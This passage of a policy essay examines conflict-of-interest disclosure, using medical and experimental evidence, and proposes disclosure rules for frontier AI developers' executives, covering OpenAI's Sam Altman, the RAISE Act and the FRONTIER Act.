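Medicine has two well-developed systems for handling conflicts of interest among expert advisers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on questions such as whether to approve a drug. Members generally serve as temporary government employees, so the federal conflict-of-interest law, Section 208, applies to them. Before a meeting, they report their financial interests in the companies it could affect, including shares, consulting work and research funding. The FDA reviews these reports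 in confidence and can exclude a member or grant a waiver, which it publishes.

Other people can speak at the same meetings during a public session. They are the closest equivalent to congressional witnesses, because they try to influence a decision without voting on it. The FDA encourages them to begin by describing any financial relationship with the company whose product is under discussion, but lets them speak even if they don't.

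Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Like the House rule, it generally covers the past 36 months. It includes consulting fees, patents, board positions and, unlike the House rule, shares and stock options. The journals disclose these interests to their readers.

| Person | Do they have to disclose related shareholdings? | Who sees the disclosure? |
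| --- | --- | --- |
| House witness from outside government | No | The public, but only for what the rule covers |
| Senate witness | Only if the committee requires it | Depends on the committee |
| Member of an FDA advisory committee | Yes | The agency; the public sees any waiver |
| Speaker in the FDA's public session | No, but the FDA encourages it | Everyone at the meeting |
| Author in a journal that uses the editors' form | Yes | The journal's readers |

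A doctor who owned shares in an AI company would therefore have to disclose them when writing about its product for one of these journals, but could recommend the product to a House committee without mentioning the shares.

The comparison is limited because FDA advisers vote on a specific product, so the agency can work out in advance which companies have a stake. A hearing on AI policy might affect thousands of companies. The journal form handles this by letting authors decide which interests are relevant, but that gives the most discretion to the people with the conflicts.

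### The case against a longer form

Most witnesses at policy hearings appear voluntarily, and some would decline if they had to publish their investments. Congress can subpoena witnesses but rarely wants to do so for advice. A company might instead send someone with fewer holdings, who would have less of a conflict but might know less about its plans. Members could also use the disclosures to embarrass witnesses they disagreed with.

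Witnesses may also have little time to complete a form. House committees normally announce hearings at least a week ahead, and can give less notice for good cause. A week is enough for a professor with a pension fund but might not be for Altman, who has reportedly invested in more than 80 companies. He could, however, draw on the conflicts form that OpenAI's directors and officers already complete every year.

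Another objection is that a witness's main interest is usually obvious, since everyone knows that the head of an AI company wants rules that suit it. This is persuasive for most corporate witnesses, and giving all of them a long questionnaire would mainly add paperwork. But a job title does not reveal cross-holdings, and the objection also fails when a witness denies having the interest that everyone would otherwise assume.

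A short addition to the House form could meet most of these objections. The form's question about fiduciary roles already identifies directors and officers of organisations with an interest in the hearing. Those witnesses would also have to list related shareholdings above some minimum value, which they could report in broad bands. A nurse or an academic with no such role would have nothing more to fill in.

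### The House Oversight Committee's letter

Congress can also ask the company. On May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it was investigating whether money from nonprofits was going into startups in ways that artificially raised their value, including startups in which an executive or director had an interest. James Comer, its Republican chairman, signed the letter. It had two requests, both due by May 22:

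- a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another relevant officer about how the company identifies and prevents conflicts of interest
- all documents and communications since 2015 about the board's audit committee, and about present and past conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers

In its letter, the committee requested information about OpenAI's policies, as The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) correctly reported. The letter contains no request for Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that the committee had demanded his testimony by May 22.

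The letter relies on press reports, including the Wall Street Journal's account of Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. At that price, Altman's stake of about a third would have been worth over $11 billion on paper. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their comments might end up in court. If so, the conflict also discouraged staff from putting their objections in writing, which would make those objections harder for a board or a congressional committee to find later.

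The letter also cites testimony that Greg Brockman owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman could therefore profit from companies in the fund that he has never invested in directly, which makes him an even less suitable stand-in when Altman recuses himself.

Four days after the letter, six Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to look into Altman's dealings. They argued that if OpenAI went public, state pension funds and ordinary savers would soon own its shares through index funds and bear the cost of any self-dealing. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court as "transparent".

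Comer's letter is a request, although his committee has the power to issue a subpoena. The committee does not have to publish what it receives. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies would show how much its executives have to report. The letter doesn't directly ask for a list of Altman's investments, but his yearly conflict forms may count as documents about the audit committee, which oversees the conflict policy. If OpenAI interpreted the request narrowly, Comer's committee could learn how the company handles conflicts without learning which ones its chief executive has.

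## Whether disclosure reduces bias

Company law, securities filings, charity returns and congressional forms all require disclosure on the assumption that people make better decisions once they know about a conflict of interest. Disclosure could improve decisions in three ways. People who hear advice from someone with a conflict might give it less weight. The person with the conflict might act more carefully, or give up the interest to avoid disclosing it. Or somebody with authority, such as a board, might take the decision away from that person. Researchers have often tested how advisers and the people they advise react to disclosure, but have rarely studied what boards and regulators do with it.

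### How listeners treat conflicted advice

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers could examine six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value for a jar, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guess was to its true value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only some of their estimators learned of this conflict.

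The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of their error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators seem to have given this advice less weight, since the gap between advice and guess grew by about $2.50. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses still went up. With disclosure, the average guess was nearly correct, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

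Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing.

The coin experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the value of the coins, so exaggerated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout, and both got feedback on their results in the later rounds. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000 on average, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings much as it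 had in the coin experiment, with estimators earning less and advisers more.

Explicit warnings may not help much either. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the answer came from a person who wanted them to guess too high, and others got a vague disclaimer like those that brokers use. The suggested answers strongly influenced the students' estimates, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

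*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) identifies one remedy, showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A board could do this by asking someone without a stake for a separate recommendation.

### Pressure to go along with the advice

Disclosure can make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reported six experiments on this effect, and *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reviewed them together with later work. In one series, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Advisers earned a reward only if the chooser picked the worse one, and most advisers recommended it.

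| Experiment | Condition | Listeners who followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to disclose | Adviser says nothing about the conflict | 52% |
| | Adviser discloses it | 81% |
| Who discloses | Adviser | 84% |
| | A third party | 52% |
| When listeners decide | While the adviser is present | 88% |
| | After the adviser has left | 50% |

Listeners trusted the advice less after a disclosure, but many followed it anyway because they did not want the adviser to lose a reward. In other experiments, people also worried that refusing would imply the adviser was biased.

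The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket, worth less than $5 on average, for completing a survey. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

A disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon who described two treatments for prostate cancer. Among those who heard him admit that surgeons are biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of the others. The men who heard the admission had more confidence in his expertise, which seems to explain the difference. Sam Altman's chairmanship of Helion could have had a similar effect on OpenAI's directors in 2022, because it was both a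 conflict of interest and a sign that he knew about fusion.

### When disclosure leads people to drop the interest

The advisers in these experiments could not get rid of their conflicts, but executives often can, by selling shares or never buying them. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether having this choice changes the result. In the study, advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while listeners saw only a small corner of it. Listeners earned $5 if their estimate was within ten dots of the correct number.

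When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. Their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 dots too high without it. In the next two experiments, advisers could choose between being paid $5 if the listener was accurate and $10 if the listener guessed at least 100 dots too high.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
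| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second experiment (101 pairs): advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% | Not tested |
| Listeners who were accurate | 14% | 35% | Not tested |
| Third experiment (248 pairs): advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Listeners who were accurate | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Disclosure helped because fewer advisers accepted a conflict. Those who accepted one were no more honest when they had to disclose it. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by about 145 with or without disclosure.

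Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, but the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the study, people may not notice when someone stays silent. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films withheld from critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't guess why there are no reviews. Similarly, few people would notice that an AI executive had never published a list of investments.

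The sums were also small. Advisers who turned down the conflict in the second experiment earned about $1.50 less on average than those who accepted it. Altman would have to give up much more, and he apparently kept his Helion stake after the Musk trial made its value public. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters larger conflicts more strongly, since a more tempting interest also looks worse. This seems doubtful for a founder or investor with billions of dollars at stake and a reputation that can survive some criticism. Disclosure is more likely to deter an executive from buying a small stake in a supplier, or a safety researcher from joining a startup's advisory board.

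Some experiments have found that disclosure also improves the behaviour of people who keep their conflicts. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe two of them. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, listeners got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect. In Church and Kuang's, listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments knew the true answer to within a narrow range, so bad advice was plainly a lie, whereas real advisers can usually claim, often truthfully, that they meant well.

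Cain is defending his own results here, but the objection applies to decisions about AI safety, which are often close calls. An executive who argues against a pause in training can rarely be proved wrong, so colleagues can't easily punish bias even if they know about the executive's holdings. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars to study advisers with reputations at stake. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

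### Drug companies' payments to doctors

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from studies of American laws that require drug companies to report what they pay doctors. Several states had such laws before the federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act took effect in 2013, and researchers have compared doctors under different rules.

*Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) analysed $316 million that 12 companies paid to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011. In states that published the payments, payments were lower among doctors who accepted less than $100 but higher among those who accepted more. Payments in states that collected the reports but kept them confidential looked no different from those in states with no disclosure law. Chen and colleagues think doctors dislike the publicity and want more money to accept it, so companies stop paying doctors who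 are not worth the extra cost and pay the others more. They could not rule out that other differences between the states explained the results.

If AI executives reacted the same way, publication would remove many minor holdings and leave the largest ones in place. Other studies disagree about whether even doctors react this way. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, tracked payments from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs to 50,000 doctors. Payments did not change significantly on average after publication, but they may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. Orthopaedic surgeons showed nearly the opposite pattern. They received more payments after the federal law, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller (*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*).

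The details of a disclosure law may matter more than whether it exists. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) attributes a 44% reduction in travel payments to a Massachusetts law, but reports no significant effect from weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. The 44% estimate is indirect, because it comes from the arrival of the federal law, when travel payments in Maryland fell by that much relative to those in Massachusetts. The researchers infer that the Massachusetts law had already been keeping payments down. The Massachusetts law also banned gifts and fined companies that broke it, so disclosure may not account for the whole reduction.

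The same three researchers had reached a different result a year earlier. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024) compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states and found that the federal law reduced the number of doctors who received meals but had no significant effect on travel payments. Both studies used the same four drug companies, so the 44% figure seems to depend heavily on the choice of comparison state and years.

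Doctors' prescriptions bear more directly on bias than the payments they receive. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied 5,730 doctors in five states. After Massachusetts passed its disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer brand-name drugs than doctors elsewhere, and those who had prescribed the most changed the most. Some of the change came before the state had published any data, so it could not have resulted from patients or employers reacting to the figures. Some doctors apparently changed because they expected publicity. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and also found fewer prescriptions in all three drug classes studied.

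The most recent study found almost no effect. In 2021 the federal disclosure law expanded to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 440,136 of these clinicians with doctors, whom the law already covered. The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than the doctors' share did, or about two more generics in every 1,000 prescriptions. This is a weak test of disclosure, because about 85% of these clinicians' prescriptions were already for generics and they received much smaller industry payments than doctors did.

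Publication can also harm people who have no conflicts of interest. A survey of 1,388 adults in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* linked the federal database to lower trust in respondents' own doctors, whether or not respondents knew that those doctors had taken money. Few people look up the details. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that listed payments. News about a few AI executives' investments might similarly reduce trust in executives who have none.

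Investors can react when a company reveals deals with its insiders, but a lower share price doesn't show whether disclosure prevented anything. A company that reports many such deals may be worth less because the deals are bad, because investors fear others like them, or because badly run companies make more of them.

### What a board or regulator can do

Unlike the listeners in these experiments, a board can hand the decision to someone else, so it has less need to judge how far to discount the advice. But directors could still feel pressure to comply. They often work with a chief executive for years, and may find it harder to imply that he is biased than ferry passengers found it to imply the same of a stranger. Sah reports that neither higher stakes nor more expert advisers removed the effect. In Altman's account of 2022, he told the directors about Helion himself and recommended it as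 a partner, which resembles the experiments where the most listeners followed the advice. It would probably be safer if someone else told the directors about the conflict and they decided after he had left the room. However, directors are more experienced than most participants in these studies and have a legal duty to the company, and nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a real board.

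Evidence from medicine suggests that overseers often fail to use their powers. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* lists what university committees can require of researchers with conflicts, including recusal and cutting a shareholding to below 5%. The committees most often require disclosure in publications and talks. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 41 medical organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 published a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to drug or device companies, so they had the information they needed to apply their rule but did not follow it.

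A public register lets outsiders check what people declare about themselves. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared declarations in 45 Danish guidelines with a government list of doctors' ties to industry. According to the list, 53% of the guideline authors had conflicts, and not all of them had declared these in the guidelines.

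Regulators may have the same problem as the states that collected payment reports and kept them confidential. If AI executives disclosed their holdings to an agency that never compared them with the companies' decisions, the disclosures would probably change very little. An agency that could inspect company records or order recusals would have more use for the disclosures, but the payment studies don't test that.

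### Privacy, recruitment and overload

Executives have a reasonable claim to privacy, and some, like Elon Musk, need expensive protection. A detailed list of someone's wealth could help thieves or blackmailers, and it might expose the finances of a spouse who never chose a public role. But a board needs to know only which companies an executive has a stake in, how large each stake is and how it is held, not addresses or account numbers. The public could receive a shorter list with values in broad bands. If Chen and colleagues are right that publicity is what deters people, though, the confidential part of the list would be useful only if the board acted on it.

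Another worry is that able people will refuse to join boards if they have to reveal their investments, though there is little direct evidence on this. Critics of the payment laws similarly predicted that publicity would stigmatise doctors who helped companies develop new treatments. Yet the study of surgeons found no effect on research payments, and Chen and colleagues found that consulting payments rose. However, doctors could often accept the publicity and keep the money, while a sought-after director can join a different board. The loss would be greatest in specialised fields such as chip design, where many of the people who understand the business have invested in it. If a candidate withdraws to avoid revealing a large stake in a supplier, the company loses an expert but also avoids a serious conflict.

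Long disclosures can hide important conflicts. Cain quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab that its employees, directors and consultants "may have" positions in the companies it writes about, which covers almost any conflict without identifying one. A complete register instead includes many irrelevant holdings, but a lawyer working for the board could compare even Altman's holdings with a list of suppliers in an afternoon.

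### Disclosure in place of divestment

Cain and Banker think the most serious danger may be that organisations rely on disclosure when they should be removing conflicts. Disclosure is attractive because it lets everybody keep their investments. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include it. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it were still recommending its shares. Many analysts worked for banks that wanted business from the companies they rated. Cain writes that the main policy response was to require more disclosure.

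OpenAI could make the same mistake if its board recorded Altman's stake in Helion every year and never asked whether he should sell it. But a board can't require an executive to sell a stake it doesn't know about, and the *Nothing to Declare* experiments suggest that some people will give up a conflict voluntarily if they know they would have to disclose it. Disclosure can also accompany a ban, as it did in Massachusetts. Cheng and colleagues cite research by King and Bearman in which gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone.

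## What a disclosure rule for frontier AI developers could require

Disclosure seems to do the most good when it reaches someone with the power to act on it, or when it persuades people to give up an interest. Lawmakers who wanted both from AI developers could adapt the disclosures that company insiders, charity managers, officials and witnesses already file. But an existing rule would work for an AI developer only if the problem it addresses also arises there, an audience can use the information, and there is a way to enforce the rule.

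Item 404, the SEC's rule on related-party transactions, passes only part of this test at OpenAI. OpenAI has the problem the rule addresses, because Sam Altman owns part of several of its business partners. But until OpenAI lists its shares, it will have neither the public investors the rule is meant to inform nor the public filings used to enforce it. Section 208, the federal ethics law that keeps officials out of matters affecting their own finances, addresses a problem closer to safety decisions. But it relies on agency ethics officials and criminal prosecutors, who have no such role in a company's decision to release a model. No existing rule passes the whole test, so a rule for AI developers would have to borrow parts from several.

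### What AI laws ask now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an influential American model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, to summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not require executives to disclose their investments. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but a colleague's secret shares in a chip supplier would probably count as neither.

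New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that the amended act defines large developers by revenue, which brings it closer to California's law.

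The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A listed developer has to name only those who own 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner after a material change, and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file or to correct false information.

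This statement identifies the developer's owners but doesn't cover its leaders' outside holdings. OpenAI would have to name the OpenAI Foundation, which has about 26% of the equity, but not Altman, who has no direct equity. Anthropic might not have to name anyone. Its founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters but far less than half of the economic value, and the act doesn't specify how to measure an "interest".

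Two other parts of the RAISE Act could be more useful. A developer's safety framework must describe its internal governance practices. If a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state could therefore enforce a recusal rule for executives if a developer wrote one into its framework, which gives developers a reason to leave it out.

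The act also allows the new office to consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could try to use this power to require a conflict-of-interest filing without new legislation. Developers would probably object that the act's examples concern incidents, protocols and safety frameworks, not personal investments. The office could answer that the list of examples is expressly incomplete and that an undisclosed interest might affect how a developer applies its framework. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

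Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies to give the staff who assess risks enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The incentive provision could apply to a bonus for an early release, but the chapter does not ask executives to list their outside holdings.

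### The federal bills and independent testers

Congress has paid more attention to the interests of testers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored this House bill, introduced on July 23. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The largest would also need continuing assessments by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether those frameworks are good enough. It has several rules on independence:

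- A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor's pay may not depend on the results.
- The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.
- Licensed organisations must report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry.
- The person in charge of an assessment must certify that the organisation has no conflicts, as later regulations define them.

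According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. Subcontractors would have to meet the same standards, so an organisation could not avoid the rules by handing sensitive work to a firm with conflicts of interest.

The ban on financial interests has the same gap as the Illinois audit law, because it covers the developer and the auditor but does not mention the developer's executives. The SEC's independence rules already address this problem in financial auditing, where an accounting firm is not independent of a client if the client's officers or directors own more than 5% of the firm. Congress could copy that rule in a sentence. Regulators could also add it to the definition of a conflict for licensed organisations,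 but the July text doesn't explicitly give them the same power over the yearly auditors.

The bill's ownership statement has the same limits as New York's. It uses the same 5% and 50% thresholds but requires renewal every year, with a penalty of $10,000 a day.

By early December 2026 there were two rivals to a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

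| Bill | Who would test the models | How it would control releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

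The SAFE draft would do the most to reduce evaluators' conflicts. If the evaluators were federal employees, Section 208 would apply to them, and executives could not choose a lenient testing firm they had invested in. The draft would also let a government body limit how fast a developer's models improve. Moving decisions from executives to officials makes the executives' holdings less important and the officials' holdings more important. But the companies would keep many decisions, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

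The White House's SI Force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. When a developer has to choose quickly among a few qualified firms, an executive could easily suggest one that he or she partly owns. Asking every candidate firm who owns it would expose this.

States could also act before Congress does. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. None of the three bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws.

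### Adapting the parts of existing rules

Company and securities law focus on directors and officers, so they can miss a head of research who makes safety decisions but isn't formally an officer. An SEC rule for investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money, offers a better model. It covers "access persons", including staff who help make investment recommendations or know about clients' trades before the public does. They must report their holdings to the firm when they start and then every year, and their trades every quarter. They also need permission before investing in a private share sale.

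AI developers face a problem that closely resembles the one at investment advisers, because their researchers and executives know about new models and contracts before outsiders do. A developer can also appoint a compliance officer to receive disclosures. But there is no equivalent enforcement, because the SEC can inspect investment advisers and has no similar power over a private AI company. A disclosure rule for AI developers could cover anyone who can approve, delay or formally recommend a safety-relevant decision. At most developers this would probably mean dozens of people rather than thousands.

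They would report any interest that such a decision could make more valuable. This would include shares and options, a fund manager's cut of profits, paid work, board seats, and the interests of a spouse or dependent child. Section 208's treatment of future employers would also suit AI companies, because people often move between them. A safety researcher who is negotiating a job at a rival has a conflict even if they own no shares.

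Executives and board members should also disclose their stock in the developer itself. Almost everyone at the company may own some, so recusal would be impractical, but directors need to compare this stock with the person's other holdings. A stake in a supplier matters most when its owner has little stock in the developer.

A rule could set its threshold using both a dollar amount, which helps measure temptation, and a percentage, which helps measure control. For example, it could cover any stake in a supplier, customer or rival that is worth more than $50,000 or exceeds 1% of the firm. Altman's $3.2 million of Cerebras shares would exceed the dollar limit, although he owned far less than 1% of the company. A $20,000 stake in a startup worth $1 million would exceed the percentage limit. Diversified funds could be exempt. Stakes in safety testers should have no minimum, because even a small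 firm's report can affect a release.

Disclosures are hard to verify. Brokerage statements can confirm listed shares, but most of the worrying stakes are in private companies. A developer could also require suppliers and testers to disclose whether any of the developer's covered people are among their owners. Helion, for example, has its own records of Altman's stake. A startup might not know who has invested through a fund, so the fund's manager would have to disclose this as well.

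Someone with access to both the holdings and the decisions could then look for connections between them. Senator Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, favours placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He does not discuss executives' investments in that piece, but such monitors would be well placed to notice when a person who opposed a pause had money in a supplier.

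The penalties in AI laws are poorly suited to enforcing a disclosure rule. New York's $1 million penalty for a first violation is less than 0.1% of the value of Altman's Helion stake at the end of 2025, and the company would pay it, not the executive who hid an interest. The FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million a day could become large, but the company would pay those too. A developer could instead write the penalty into employment contracts, so that anyone who concealed an interest would have to hand over the profit from it and could lose their job. This would work at both private and listed companies if the board was willing to enforce it.

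### A statement for each safety decision

Existing rules require disclosure when a company makes a deal, when someone takes a job, or at set intervals, but not when an executive is about to decide whether a model is safe. The closest precedent is at the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside advisers report relevant interests before each meeting. AI developers could similarly attach a statement of interests to every major safety-relevant decision.

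New York's law already requires a document for some of these decisions, so in those cases the statement would need only an extra page.

| Decision | Document required by the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | A public report before or at the time of release |
| Making a material change to the safety framework | The new framework and a public justification within 30 days |
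| Using models inside the company | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Choosing an outside tester | None at the time, though the release report covers how far testers took part |
| Rejecting or ending a pause in training | None specifically for this decision |

The last two decisions leave the weakest record, although they are among the ones that outside holdings are most likely to influence.

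Suppose safety staff recommend a three-week pause. A compliance officer lists the firms it could affect, including a power company negotiating a contract with the developer, and checks the list against the holdings of everyone taking part in the decision. The officer finds that the chief executive owns a third of the power company and tells the independent directors. The chief executive answers their factual questions and leaves the room. The directors hear from someone without a stake, then decide. The statement records the interest, which outcome would benefit the chief executive, what the chief executive did, and who decided.

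A rule could have the officer disclose the conflict and the directors decide in private, because listeners in the experiments felt less pressure under those conditions. It could also require a record of which outcome would benefit the owner, since the same holding can encourage haste in one case and delay in another. This would also prevent vague statements that participants "may have" interests in technology companies.

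The duty to file a statement has to begin when staff recommend a pause, because otherwise a chief executive who rejected every pause would never have to file. This still leaves a gap, since staff who expect a refusal may never make a formal recommendation, and then no statement would be required.

In an emergency, anyone with the authority to stop a dangerous training run should be able to do so at once, even if they own shares in a rival, and file the disclosure statement afterwards. The rule should be stricter about who can restart a run than about who can stop one, because a mistaken stop might waste a few days of computing, while restarting a dangerous run could cause irreversible harm.

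Companies would have good reasons not to publish these statements immediately, since news that directors were considering a pause could move the share price and help competitors. The directors could see the full statement at the time, a regulator could receive it within weeks, and the public could read a shorter version in the report on the finished model. If a developer abandoned the model, the rule would need another deadline for publication, such as a year after the decision.

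The paperwork seems manageable. A developer that made 20 such decisions a year, with ten people involved in each, would need 200 checks. Most would take only minutes if the company kept its list of holdings up to date. Defining a major decision would probably be harder, since executives could split a large change into several small ones. A rule could reduce this risk by letting the head of safety or any independent director demand a statement.

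### One executive under eight rules

An invented example shows how differently these rules work. The chief executive of a listed AI developer has five outside interests:

- a third of a power company that has a contract with the developer
- 8% of a private company that sells it training data
- $40,000 in a technology mutual fund that owns some of the developer's stock
- a spouse on the board of a chip maker that supplies it
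- $5 million in a private firm that tests its models, which is 6.25% of the firm

The developer pays each of the four companies more than $120,000 a year, and its other insiders own none of them. The chief executive has no job or board seat at any of them. The table lists the interests that each rule would reveal. For Section 208, it lists the interests that would bar the executive from taking part in a matter affecting the company concerned.

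| Rule | Power company | Data seller | Fund | Spouse's board seat | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 404 | Yes, unless competitive bids or regulated rates set the price | No | No | No | No |
| Section 208, if the executive were a federal official | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the matter affects the spouse's pay or shares | Yes |
| Form 278e, if the executive were a senior federal official | Yes | Yes | Yes | The spouse's source of pay and any shares | Yes |
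| Schedule L, if the developer were a charity | No, because a third is less than 35% | No | No | No | No |
| House witness form | No | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act ownership statement | No | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act audit rule, July text | No | No | No | No | Not clearly |
| A statement for each safety decision | Yes, if affected | Yes, if affected | No | Yes, if affected | Yes, if affected |

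Under Item 404, investors would learn about the power company but not the tester, which has the most direct connection to safety. The data seller and the tester are both exempt because the executive owns less than ten percent of each. If the SEC removed that exemption for firms that test a company's products, investors would learn about the tester without having to read about every small holding.

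Form 278e would reveal the most, but readers would have to work out that the tester matters and that the fund hardly does. The spouse's board seat is a difficult case even under ethics law. Section 208 attributes the spouse's own financial interests to the official, but not the chip maker's. A separate impartiality rule could require the official to stay out of a contract with the chip maker, and an AI developer would need a similar rule.

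Directors need to see all the holdings that a decision affects, with their values, because a partial disclosure could mislead them. Suppose an executive owns a stake in the firm that tests the company's models and a much larger stake in its power supplier, and the directors must decide whether to delay a model for two months of additional testing. The delay would bring the testing firm more fees but could reduce the company's next order for power. Directors who knew only about the stake in the testing firm might suspect the executive of being too cautious, when the larger stake gives the executive a reason to hurry.

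### Five policy options

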